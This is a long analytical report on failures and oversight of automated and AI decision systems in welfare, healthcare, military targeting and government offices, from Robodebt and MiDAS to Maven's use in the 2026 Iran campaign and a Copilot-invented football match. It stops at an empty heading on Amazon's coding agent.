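Later tests of the first version mostly agreed with the Michigan result. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies covering 922,754 people or hospital stays and found an AUC of 0.65. But a weak model can still help if staff respond well to it. In a randomized trial of about 600 emergency patients at MetroHealth in Cleveland, published in 2022, patients got antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours when doctors and pharmacists saw the model's alerts, compared with 3.0 hours when they didn't.

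In 2022, Epic released a second version that hospitals can adjust to their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient visits in four health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version on the same patients. When the researchers set it to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, about twice the first version's share.

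The score needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 in one system to 37 in another, so a hospital that copied another's setting could miss many cases or overwhelm its staff with alerts. The test also left out the 10% to 30% of sepsis cases that developed in the first hour before a blood count was available. It measured predictions and did not compare patients' outcomes with and without the alerts. In August 2025, 95 healthcare organizations were using the second version, and more than 100 were still using the first.

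### Michigan's MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency turned to automation when it was short of money. Unemployment in the state had peaked at 15.3%, and by 2010 the agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion (University of Michigan, 2024). In October 2013 the agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which cost about $47 million, to decide whether claimants had committed fraud.

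Claimants who later sued described how MiDAS flagged claims as fraudulent. It looked for discrepancies between what claimants and their employers had reported. Employers reported pay by the quarter, and the system could spread that pay evenly across the weeks. Someone who earned $6,000 in the first half of a quarter and then lost the job could therefore appear to have been earning while claiming benefits. MiDAS sent questions to the claimant's online account, which many people no longer checked, and could treat a failure to reply as evidence of fraud. The state then demanded repayment plus a penalty of up to four times the amount, and seized wages and tax refunds to collect.

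A discrepancy can show that the agency overpaid someone, but fraud also requires intent. Michigan acknowledged that no employee had checked the computer's conclusions, according to Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants falsely accused*. It also applied the system to claims from as early as 2007, so some people had to explain paychecks from six years earlier.

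The automated decisions ended in August 2015. The state reviewed more than 20,000 of them and found that 93% were wrong. Michigan Building Trades' *Unemployment Agency to issue $20.8M refunds for false jobless fraud* (2017) reports that a full review of 62,784 cases reversed 85% of the fraud findings. The 85% rate may apply only to findings the computer made alone, since the state had separately put the error rate at 44% when staff were involved. Some of the people cleared of fraud may still have been overpaid, but they did not owe the penalties.

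Michigan refunded $20.8 million. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that claimants could also seek compensation, and the state settled for $20 million. The settlement excluded many of those wrongly accused because it covered only people whose money the state first took on or after March 9, 2015 (Michigan Public, 2022). About 8,100 people qualified, an average of roughly $2,500 each before legal fees. The contractors who built and sold the system paid four claimants a total of $180,000.

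### Robodebt

Australia's welfare agency made a similar inference from annual income. Australians on benefits report their earnings every two weeks, and the government reduces each payment based on that fortnight's earnings. The tax office receives figures from employers that may cover a whole year. Before 2015, officials chose about 20,000 files a year in which the two records differed, checked them by hand and asked employers for details. Under the scheme that became known as Robodebt, the government planned 866,857 reviews covering just three past years, with as little human involvement as possible.

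If a person did not explain the difference, or confirmed only the annual total, the system divided the employer's figure evenly across the fortnights. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the second half. For simplicity, assume a benefit of A$550 a fortnight that falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100.

| Amount per fortnight | First 13 fortnights | Last 13 fortnights |
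|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Earnings after averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit paid, correctly | None claimed | A$550 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | None claimed | A$100 |
| False debt | A$0 | A$450 |

The person reported everything correctly and owes nothing, but the false debt comes to A$5,850 over 13 fortnights. A 10% penalty would raise it to A$6,435.

Averaging works only when earnings are steady. The Conversation's *Why Robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* reports that less than 3% of recipients of youth payments and 5% to 10% of recipients of parenting payments had stable income over a year. People could avoid a false debt by producing payslips, but some needed payslips from five years earlier, and the department's website had told them to keep theirs for six months. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people made contact.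 The department launched the online system nationally in September 2016 without properly evaluating the pilots.

Officials had known about the legal problem from the beginning. Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) reprints the overview of the official inquiry, which found that government lawyers had warned in late 2014 that averaging might not fit the law, which required actual fortnightly income. In February 2015 officials told the responsible minister, Scott Morrison, that the plan would need new legislation. The proposal that went to Cabinet weeks later did not mention averaging and said no legislation was needed. The government expected the wider package to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through this measure.

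By January 2017, newspapers were reporting many cases of people with demonstrably wrong debts. In April, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, nevertheless concluded that the scheme met legal requirements, and ministers cited this finding for years. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman and that another had misled colleagues who were preparing the Cabinet proposal. The Commission did not refer either official for prosecution because it lacked enough admissible evidence.

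A tribunal that hears benefit appeals also rejected averaging in several cases. The department corrected those debts but kept using the method on everyone else, which was easier because the tribunal did not publish its decisions. In August 2018 an outside law firm advised in a draft that averaging was unlawful, and the department never asked for a final version. The government did not stop relying on averaging alone until November 2019, after its Solicitor-General gave the same advice.

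In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), Justice Jonathan Beach of the Federal Court of Australia put the unlawful debts claimed from about 433,000 people at A$1.763 billion or more. The government had collected about A$751 million of this and later repaid it. On June 23, 2026, Beach approved a settlement of up to A$548.5 million, including A$475 million in compensation, on top of A$112 million from an earlier settlement. Most claimants can choose a fixed payment of A$1,000 or A$1,750, or ask for an individual assessment. Partners and relatives may also qualify if a Robodebt contributed to someone's death and they developed a psychiatric illness as a result.

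Services Australia expects the fixed payments to end in March 2027 and the individual ones to start in mid-2028 (*New robodebt class action settlement*). The company that helped fund the lawsuit has appealed over the A$35 million share the court allowed it.

SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. That figure appears to include the debts the government refunded or canceled, which it was never entitled to collect. The two settlements alone total about A$660 million.

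### Who bore the errors and how long they took to surface

| System | Start of wide use | Who bore most of the errors | First strong public evidence | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mammography CAD | About 2002 | Women called back needlessly, and Medicare | 2007 | Separate payment ended in 2017 |
| Epic sepsis model | 2018 | Patients, and staff answering false alerts | 2021 | New version in 2022, but many hospitals kept the old one |
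| MiDAS | October 2013 | Benefit claimants | 2016 | Automated decisions had ended in 2015; refunds came in 2017 |
| Robodebt | September 2016 | Current and former benefit recipients | December 2016 | Averaging alone ended in November 2019 |

Patients could not detect the medical errors themselves. A woman with a false alarm does not know whether the radiologist would have called her back without CAD, and a patient with sepsis does not know that an alert should have sounded. Researchers needed records of tens or hundreds of thousands of people to find the errors. In the sepsis case, a hospital that used the model had the data and a reason to look, since its staff had to answer the false alerts.

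Welfare recipients often knew at once that an accusation was wrong, because they knew when they had worked. The agencies had less incentive to believe them. A false debt looked like a saving in the accounts until someone disproved it, and the agencies left that to the person billed. Newspapers reported Robodebt's errors within about three months of the national launch, but the government continued the scheme for almost three more years.

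## Military AI from Project Maven to the 2026 Iran campaign

Unlike the welfare and medical software, Project Maven, the Pentagon's best-known AI program, began partly out of fear of competitors. In 2017 Deputy Secretary of Defense Robert Work set up a small team to bring AI into military operations and told it in a memo to help maintain the military's advantage over "increasingly capable adversaries and competitors" (Probasco 2024, *Building the Tech Coalition*).

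The Pentagon was also short of analysts. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes drones that sometimes filmed Iraq and Afghanistan around the clock without anyone reviewing the footage. In 2022 an executive at the satellite company Maxar estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to examine a single day's images from its satellites.

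### From labeling video to choosing targets

Maven's first product labeled people, vehicles and types of building in video from a small drone. The team sent it to the Middle East in December 2017. According to a news report that Deep Blue Horizon (2017) reposted, the software was right about 60% of the time after a few days and about 80% just over a week into the trial, after engineers had updated it several times. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after employees protested, and the data-analysis company Palantir became the main contractor.

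Palantir then built the Maven Smart System, which combines image recognition with many other sources of intelligence. The Army's 18th Airborne Corps, a headquarters that sends troops to crises at short notice, turned it into a targeting tool through the Scarlet Dragon exercises, which began in 2020. Soldiers and programmers improved it together in 90-day cycles. CSIS and Probasco describe these steps from sensor to strike.

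1. The platform collects drone video, satellite and radar images, intercepted signals and documents. In 2024 US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, was feeding it 179 sources of data.
2. Algorithms find possible targets in the images and draw a yellow box around each one on the user's screen.
3. Analysts confirm or reject the labels.
4. Staff work out what each object is and where it is, discard those they may not lawfully attack, and rank the rest. Language models can help by finding patterns in thousands of detections and suggesting courses of action.
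5. The platform compares the aircraft and other weapons nearby by distance, fuel and time to strike, and recommends some of them.
6. A request goes up the chain of command, and a commander approves or refuses it.
7. The unit fires, and analysts assess the damage.

It is unclear how much of the ranking and legal screening people still do. Tech Brew describes a prioritized list that Maven compiles for a commander, and the Brennan Center, a legal research institute, cites reports that the military also used AI in Iran to evaluate whether strikes were legal. The commander still makes the decision but relies on information that software has compiled, as air-defense controllers did with SAGE.

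### What the tests measured

In tests with the 18th Airborne Corps that became public in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Its training images came mostly from deserts, and it did worse elsewhere. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson's 2026 book on Maven, gives success rates of 70% in Afghanistan and 30% in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle. Maven also had trouble with snow in Ukraine and with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets.

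CSIS reports that Maven has improved dramatically since 2024, but most figures made public since then measure speed and use rather than accuracy.

An accuracy of 60% may be tolerable if analysts catch the errors. In a hypothetical example, the software flags 1,000 objects as military vehicles, and 600 of them are. Analysts approve all 600. If they also catch nine in ten of the 400 errors, they approve 640 objects in total, of which 40, or about 6%, are wrong. If they are in a hurry and catch only half, they approve 800, of which 200, or 25%, are wrong, even though the software is just as accurate.

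The best evidence for Maven concerns staffing. In the Scarlet Dragon exercises, a cell of about 20 people matched the performance of the cell of more than 2,000 that handled urgent targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. That hundredfold difference is too large to be explained by the details of the comparison. Republic World's *US Army’s Scarlet Dragon Experiments Revolutionize Targeting with Maven Smart System* reports that passing a target to a missile unit took over 12 hours in the first exercise and now takes under a minute.

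The exercises showed less about whether Maven improves decisions. Developers took part, so the exercises were not an independent operational test. The first target was an inflatable tank with no crew trying to hide it. The corps's commander judged progress by targeting efficiency, which is a better measure than software milestones but does not show whether the targets were the right ones.

### Gospel and Lavender

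Israel's army used AI to select targets on a large scale in Gaza after Hamas attacked Israel on October 7, 2023. One system, the Gospel, recommends buildings and other structures as targets. According to Tech Brew, a former chief of staff of the army said an Israeli system could generate about 100 targets a day, compared with about 50 a year previously.

In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 and its Hebrew partner Local Call published accounts of another system, Lavender, from six unnamed intelligence officers. The officers said that Lavender rated how likely residents of Gaza were to belong to an armed group and marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants early in the war. A check of a sample had found Lavender wrong in about 10% of cases. Officers said they often spent about 20 seconds on a person before approving a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

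If those figures are right, about 3,700 of the people marked were not militants. One officer could have checked all 37,000 in about 206 hours at 20 seconds each. Spending half an hour on each would have taken 18,500 hours. Checking only that a target was male would also not have caught any man the system had marked by mistake.

The army disputed the report. It said that it used no AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one, that Lavender was a database for cross-checking intelligence, and that analysts had to verify independently that each target met its rules. The two accounts of the software may differ less than they seem to, since a database that combines many sources can also be used to rank people. They conflict more sharply over the review, where the army cited its rules and the officers described their own practice. Outsiders cannot check the sample or the time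 the officers spent.

### Fewer testers and faster fielding

In May 2025 Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth ordered the staff of the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation cut from 94 people to 46. He said that a review had found redundant work and that the cut would save more than $300 million a year. The office's legal duties stayed the same.

On January 9, 2026, Hegseth issued an AI strategy for the Department of War, the administration's name for the Department of Defense. It describes military AI as a race in which "speed wins" (Department of War, 2026), and several provisions change how the Pentagon tests and buys AI.

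- The Pentagon must be able to deploy new models within 30 days of their public release, and this is a primary criterion for buying them.
- A monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement that is not in a statute. Hegseth's list of "blockers" to eliminate includes those in testing, security approval and contracting.
- Decisions about future funding depend mainly on how much people use an AI system and on its effect on missions. Exercises that do not meaningfully include AI face a review of their money.
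- Contracts for AI services must allow "any lawful use".

Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In AI research, alignment usually means how closely a system's behavior matches what people intend. In the memo, he does not define the word or give evidence for the comparison, which probably holds for some uses and fails for others. A model that summarizes supply reports badly may waste an hour of a clerk's time, while one that misreads intelligence about a building may get people killed.

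The 30-day rule also allows much less time than the process that produced the Maven Smart System, in which the 18th Airborne Corps had 90 days to build, try and correct each version. Under the new rule, several models could arrive within one such cycle. Basing funding on usage also turns usage into a target, which could make it a less reliable measure, as Goodhart's law describes.

### The dispute with Anthropic

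Until 2026, the language model in the Maven Smart System was Anthropic's Claude. Palantir had brought it onto classified networks under a partnership announced in November 2024, and Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the court opinion covering what happened next.

Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. On February 24, 2026, Hegseth demanded that the company accept all lawful uses by February 27, and it refused on February 26. On March 3 he formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk. Three days later the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

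The Pentagon argued that a supplier able to change its model's behavior could disable the software when the military needed it. Officials cited an Anthropic executive's questions about how a contractor had used Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, apparently the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3. Anthropic replied that officials had misunderstood the episode and that it had no remote "kill switch".

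On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. The majority held that the law covers the risk of a supplier manipulating a product, whatever the supplier's motives. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law addressed deliberate subversion and did not cover a contractor that openly enforced its own restrictions. A federal judge in California had set aside a separate designation in August under a narrower law. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree.

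Whichever side was right about the law, the Pentagon had come to depend on one supplier before it had a replacement. Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of research, said the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor" and that adding other models to classified systems took a lot of work. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that on May 1 the Pentagon raised the number of companies allowed to supply advanced models to its most secret networks from one to eight.

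### A thousand targets in a day

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026, the day after Hegseth's deadline. Central Command used Claude through the Maven Smart System to generate and prioritize about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The military was relying on Claude in combat three days before Hegseth labeled it a risk.

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said US forces used the platform to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, according to Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*. That is an average of about 340 a day. CSIS estimates that striking 1,000 targets in a day was ten times what the military could do before it had the platform. GZERO Media (2026) cites Manson's figure that adding language models raised the platform's capacity from about 1,000 targets a day to 5,000.

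Reviewing 1,000 targets for 30 minutes each would take 500 analyst-hours. The table shows this workload in 12-hour shifts and the time each target would get from a 20-person cell, the size used in Scarlet Dragon.

| Targets per day | Analyst-hours at 30 minutes each | Analysts needed | Minutes per target with 20 analysts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 340 (campaign average) | 170 | 15 | 42 |
| 1,000 (first day) | 500 | 42 | 14 |
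| 5,000 (claimed capacity) | 2,500 | 209 | 3 |

A pace of 1,000 targets a day does not prove that reviews were hasty. The 2003 cell had more than 2,000 people, and the military could have assigned 42 analysts, or even 209, to the reviews. Planners may also have reviewed many fixed sites, such as air bases, long before the war. But a careful review usually needs more than one specialist, such as an intelligence analyst, a lawyer and someone who estimates the likely damage to nearby buildings, which would multiply the hours. Tech Brew reports that AI apparently cut the number of people identifying targets in Iran to about 20. If that is right and the same people also reviewed the targets, they had at most 14 minutes for each one on the first day.

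Manson told GZERO Media that commanders still make the final decision, but that the pace is eroding their ability to cross-check the information behind it. According to Probasco, Army leaders had hoped for an even faster pace, with units making 1,000 decisions an hour to strike or dismiss a target. Twenty people dividing that work would have 72 seconds for each decision.

Pentagon figures show heavy use of the platform by staff in the campaign. Classified use rose 89% from one month to the next, and use of language models rose 4,425% to a peak of about 20 billion tokens (the fragments of text such models process) a day. These numbers and the total of 13,000 measure activity, much as Army counts of shells and operations did in Vietnam, and don't show how many targets were mistakes or how much the strikes weakened Iran.

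### The strike on a school in Minab

On the first day of the war, missiles hit an elementary school next to a Revolutionary Guard base in Minab, in southern Iran. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), a United Nations mission counted 157 deaths and attributed the attack to the United States. Other counts range from 150 to 175. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, reports that at least 123 of the dead were children.

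The Pentagon began an inquiry in March but has not published it, although lawmakers demanded its release in July. Most of what is known about its findings comes from officials who spoke to Bloomberg for a September story. They described several causes, including flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staffing cuts and too much reliance on AI. Erfan's headline therefore goes further than the findings, since AI was one cause among several.

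凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of the American reporting, reports that the military had listed the site as a military facility years earlier. By 2018, commercial satellite images showed brightly colored walls and a soccer field. American analysts noticed the change in 2019, but they recorded it in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database.

Some Central Command staff had reportedly expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in intelligence. If both accounts are right, the staff made an error of omission, apparently taking the lack of a warning as a sign that the information was sound. The Patriot crews of 2003 had made a different error by acting on a wrong identification.

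Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target. Even if it did, the software's contribution is unclear, because a wrong database entry could also have put the school on a list that people compiled by hand. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision, but he was not reporting a finding of the inquiry. It is also not publicly known how long anyone spent reviewing the target. Half an hour of review might not have changed the outcome if the reviewer relied on the same database, but a quick look at a recent commercial image probably would have.

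### The case for speed

Slow decisions can also cause deaths. If staff take six hours to approve a strike on a missile launcher, it may survive to fire at a city or a base that evening. Inquiries into the targeting process rarely cover those deaths, so a debate that considers only mistaken strikes understates the harm of moving slowly. An army that can act in minutes may also deter an attack that a slower one would invite.

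The older methods were not especially careful. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who founded Project Maven, said that staff used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analyzing it. Software that gathers the data could give people more time to think about each target and still speed up the whole process. People also made terrible errors without AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which the US government blamed on outdated maps. Stanley argues that people and machines that check each other will make fewer mistakes than either would alone.

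Using a system is sometimes the quickest way to find its faults. Maven's early accuracy rose from 60% to 80% in about a week because engineers could see it fail on real video. Soldiers in the Scarlet Dragon exercises later noticed that an algorithm did worse when the weather changed, and they worked with developers to improve it. Laboratory tests would not have covered every kind of weather. The Pentagon also had a reputation for moving too slowly. Michael thought it had under-deployed AI for years, according to Annett and Giordano (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*. Even Kane and Chaudhry, who criticize the January strategy, agree that many of the barriers it removed should have gone long before.

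These are strong arguments for fielding AI quickly where errors show up quickly. An analyst can see within seconds that a yellow box labeled as a tank surrounds a truck, and can correct the label before anyone acts on it. Errors in a strike are much harder to learn from because the target is in enemy territory, the people who know what the building was are dead or on the other side, and the military has reasons to keep its findings secret. Officials reportedly knew within hours that the United States was responsible for Minab, yet almost eight months later the inquiry was still unpublished.

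### Oversight after the campaign

On June 5, 2026, the president signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and for deploying new models within a month. It also makes assurance, meaning evidence that AI is reliable and controllable, one of four priorities. But Kane and Chaudhry point out that it assigns no office or money to that work. They argue that haste could defeat its own purpose, because operators will lose trust in a model whose weaknesses nobody has identified and avoid using it. The Pentagon missed its July deadline for the first demonstrations of the strategy's main projects.

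The Pentagon justifies Responsible AI, its program for trustworthy AI, partly as a way to speed adoption, since people are more willing to use tools they trust. GAO, Congress's auditor, examined the program in *Artificial Intelligence*, published on October 14, 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) summarizes the audit's findings. Of the 64 tasks in the program's 2022 plan, 29 (45%) were unfinished as of April 2026. In February, only three of the program's ten authorized posts were filled, and officials said they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganization. The council that coordinates the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, partly because staff were busy with a toolkit for generative AI.

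The auditors did not link any of these gaps to a particular failure, and an unfinished task may matter little. They also asked ten military organizations about one AI project each. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that four said none of their project's requirements matched the department's principles for responsible AI, and three were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's output. Ten projects cannot represent the 378 that the Pentagon reported in February. The department accepted both of GAO's recommendations, to give the council a charter and to address the staff shortage.

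## Generative AI in government offices, police forces and firms, 2022–2026

The Pentagon was also giving AI to clerks and contracting officers while commanders were using it to choose targets. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and anyone could try it at home before their employer had a policy on it. Many employees therefore knew generative AI before their organizations bought any, which was not true of SAGE or the Epic sepsis model.

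### How fast agencies adopted it

US federal agencies publish a yearly inventory of their AI use cases. It listed more than 3,600 in 2025, which was 69% more than in 2024 and five times as many as in 2023, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) puts the one-year increase at 105%, probably because it used an earlier, incomplete count for 2024.

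Changes in reporting account for some of the growth in disclosed federal AI use. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that NASA's total rose from 18 to 425 because it began listing research projects it had previously left out. Without NASA, the increase was about 50%. Generative AI use grew faster than AI use as a whole. At 11 agencies that GAO examined, it rose from 32 uses in 2023 to 282 in 2024.

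Of these projects, nearly 60% of those for which agencies gave a stage were pilots or earlier. The inventory also marks "high-impact" uses, in which AI is the main basis for a decision that seriously affects people. More than 85% of the high-impact uses already deployed lacked some of the required information about testing, monitoring or appeals. An agency may have run a test without reporting it, but outsiders can't tell. The inventory leaves out the Pentagon and projects run through the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting office that Elon Musk led in early 2025.

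Companies did not obviously adopt AI faster than government agencies did. *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites a Census Bureau survey in which 19.5% of firms and 36.1% of establishments with more than 250 employees were using AI in May 2026. By the end of 2025, more than three-quarters of the largest federal agencies had given a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees. The survey and agency figures are not directly comparable, because employees who have a chatbot license may not use it.

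### What the GenAI.mil user counts measure

GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for commercial chatbots, opened on December 9, 2025, with Google's Gemini and became the most widely reported example of fast adoption in government. Officials gave these figures for its users.

| Date | Users | How officials described them |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 80,000 | People using AI before the launch |
| February 2026 | Over 1 million | Unique users since the launch |
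| May 2026 | 1.3 million | Users, who had sent over 57 million prompts |
| June 12, 2026 | 1.5 million | People using AI "every day" |
| Late June 2026 | Over 1.6 million | People who "have used" the portal |
| September 22, 2026 | 1.7 million | People who "have used" it, with 500,000 using AI almost daily |
| September 24, 2026 | Over 2 million | Users in one week |

The rise from 80,000 to 1.5 million people comes from the Pentagon's Emil Michael, in DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026). His claim that these people used AI every day is hard to reconcile with the 57 million prompts that CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026) reported three weeks earlier. Over the roughly 119 weekdays since the launch, that came to about 480,000 prompts a day, so no more than about 480,000 people could have used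 the portal on an average weekday. The average user had sent about 44 prompts in more than five months, or fewer than two a week.

The 1.5 million was therefore almost certainly a count of everyone who had tried the portal, the wording Department of War (2026) used two weeks later. In September another official said that about half a million people were using generative AI "pretty much every day" (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*). That is a large number for a nine-month-old system, but a third of what Michael's statement implied. The weekly figure in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) is higher than the count, given two days earlier, of everyone who had ever used the portal, so at least one of the counts was out of date or defined differently.

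The starting point is also uncertain. Michael dated the 80,000 to December 2025, while the official whom Harper quotes dated it to the start of the administration, almost a year earlier. The 80,000 probably excludes staff who used public chatbots for work without telling anyone.

None of these numbers shows whether the work got better. Constantin (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*, notes that the Pentagon has published no error rates or quality measures for the portal. Michael said a report to Congress that took 200 staff hours now takes five. That may well be true of a routine report, but he did not compare the two versions or the time people spent checking the draft. The January strategy's funding rule also gives managers a reason to raise the count.

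### How agencies buy AI

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) examined 13 AI purchases by the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs (VA) and the General Services Administration, which buys for the whole government. GAO chose the purchases for variety, so they illustrate how agencies buy AI but can't be used to estimate how common a problem is.

Some agencies started with a need and looked for a product. The Department of Veterans Affairs, for example, hired a company to build a program that searched veterans' survey answers for signs of suicidal thoughts. In other cases the vendor introduced the technology. The General Services Administration bought software for tracking building maintenance, and the vendor added a chatbot that nobody had asked for.

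The agency-led route lets officials write down what the system must do and how they will test it. It is slow, and VA leaders said an ordinary contract could take two years to award, by which time the technology is old. The vendor-led route is faster but may leave the agency without contract terms covering AI. For example, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) wanted generative AI to help communities write disaster plans. It used an existing contract to meet its deadlines, and then could not require the vendor to test the system after the award.

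The Pentagon first funded Project Maven without documented requirements in order to get it quickly, and officials later found that they could not hold vendors to their weekly deliverables. They have since added performance requirements to new contracts. Buyers who know the price can also refuse, as the Army did when it turned down targeting software for a new combat vehicle because the license would have cost about $300,000 per vehicle per year, or more than $500 million a year for the fleet.

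Agencies had dropped at least three of the 13 systems by February 2026. VA retired the suicide-prevention program in January 2023, before it went into regular use, because the improvement it offered did not justify the cost. The decision was sensible, but officials recorded no lessons from it, although other buyers need such evidence and VA was buying several other tools for the same purpose. FEMA staff found that a program for spotting storm damage in aerial images confused different types of dwelling. They told the vendor but kept no record of the advice. None of the four agencies required staff to record such lessons, and all four agreed to change this.

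### The VA contract tool

In February 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to review their contracts within 30 days. The Department of Veterans Affairs had about 76,000. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no experience in health care or government, joined DOGE's team there on March 17 and had a working program for reviewing contracts the next day. ProPublica, a nonprofit news organization, obtained the results and the code for the program, which worked in four steps.

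1. It took the first 10,000 characters of each contract, which are usually a summary, and gave them to an older OpenAI model that VA already had under contract.
2. The model extracted the contract number, the value and other details.
3. In a second pass over the same opening pages, the model decided whether the contract was "munchable", meaning that VA could cancel it. The main tests were whether the work directly supported patient care and whether VA's own staff could do it.
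4. Lavingia gave the sorted list to VA employees, who were to decide.

The program flagged more than 2,000 contracts. Its instructions did not define the terms they relied on, so the model flagged internet service for VA offices as too far removed from patients. It also flagged the maintenance of ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients. ProPublica found that the model had extracted no details from the lift contract and had classified the work as administrative by default.

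Corrections pushed the program toward flagging more contracts. Every earlier mistake mentioned in the instructions was a case where the model had flagged too few, and nobody seems to have added a rule after it flagged an essential contract.

The model also valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000. At that value, the contracts would have totaled about $37 billion, five times what VA requested for all its information technology in fiscal year 2026. Adding up the values would have exposed the error, and the correct figures were in a public database.

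Lavingia said that reviewing 76,000 contracts by hand in 30 days was impossible. It would have been hard, but VA had nearly 500,000 employees, and staff reviewers would have known what equipment such as a ceiling lift was. At half an hour per contract, the review would have taken 38,000 hours, or a month of full-time work for about 216 people.

VA defended the review, saying that experts and senior staff checked every decision. ProPublica identified at least two dozen flagged contracts that VA had canceled, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing machine used in cancer research. It is unclear how much the program's flags influenced these cancellations, because VA did not explain its decisions and DOGE had been canceling contracts there before Lavingia arrived. At that time, employees sometimes had only hours to object, in no more than 255 characters. A human review under those limits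 would not have caught many of the program's errors.

Two senators asked VA's inspector general to investigate, according to Government Executive (2025). DOGE's claims were unreliable elsewhere too. In August 2026, GAO's *DOGE Wall of Receipts* (2026) found that some of the $110 billion in savings DOGE had listed for canceled contracts, grants and leases was wrong or lacked evidence.

### A soccer match that never happened

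Before Aston Villa played Maccabi Tel Aviv in Birmingham on November 6, 2025, West Midlands Police gave intelligence to the local safety advisory group, which advises on public events. The intelligence helped justify a ban on the Israeli club's fans. One item described an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham United that never took place.

When members of Parliament asked about the error, Chief Constable Craig Guildford denied that the force had used AI and blamed "one individual doing one Google search", according to Inside World Football's *West Midlands Police apologises for Aston Villa-Maccabi Tel Aviv debacle*. In January 2026 he acknowledged that the match had come from Microsoft's Copilot, a chatbot that many organizations get with their office software. An interviewee had told Sir Andy Cooke, the chief inspector of constabulary, the same thing during his inquiry, according to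 the news site Commsrisk's report on his letter.

A language model generates plausible text, and a match between two real clubs is plausible. Anyone could have checked it against a list of West Ham's matches in a minute. Cooke attributed the police's failure to do so to confirmation bias, the tendency to read new information as support for existing beliefs, according to Police Professional's *‘Confirmation bias’ influenced WMP’s recommendation to ban Maccabi Tel Aviv fans*. He found that the force had overstated the threat from Maccabi's fans and understated the threat to them. The force might therefore have recommended the ban even without the invented match.

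Automation bias may also have played a part, since the AI's output matched the police's view and nobody had a reason to check it. The error got through partly because the people who read the intelligence did not know where it had come from, and Guildford could not have warned them if he did not know either.

The force apologized and suspended Copilot. The Home Secretary, Shabana Mahmood, said she had lost confidence in Guildford, who retired.

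### Amazon's coding agent

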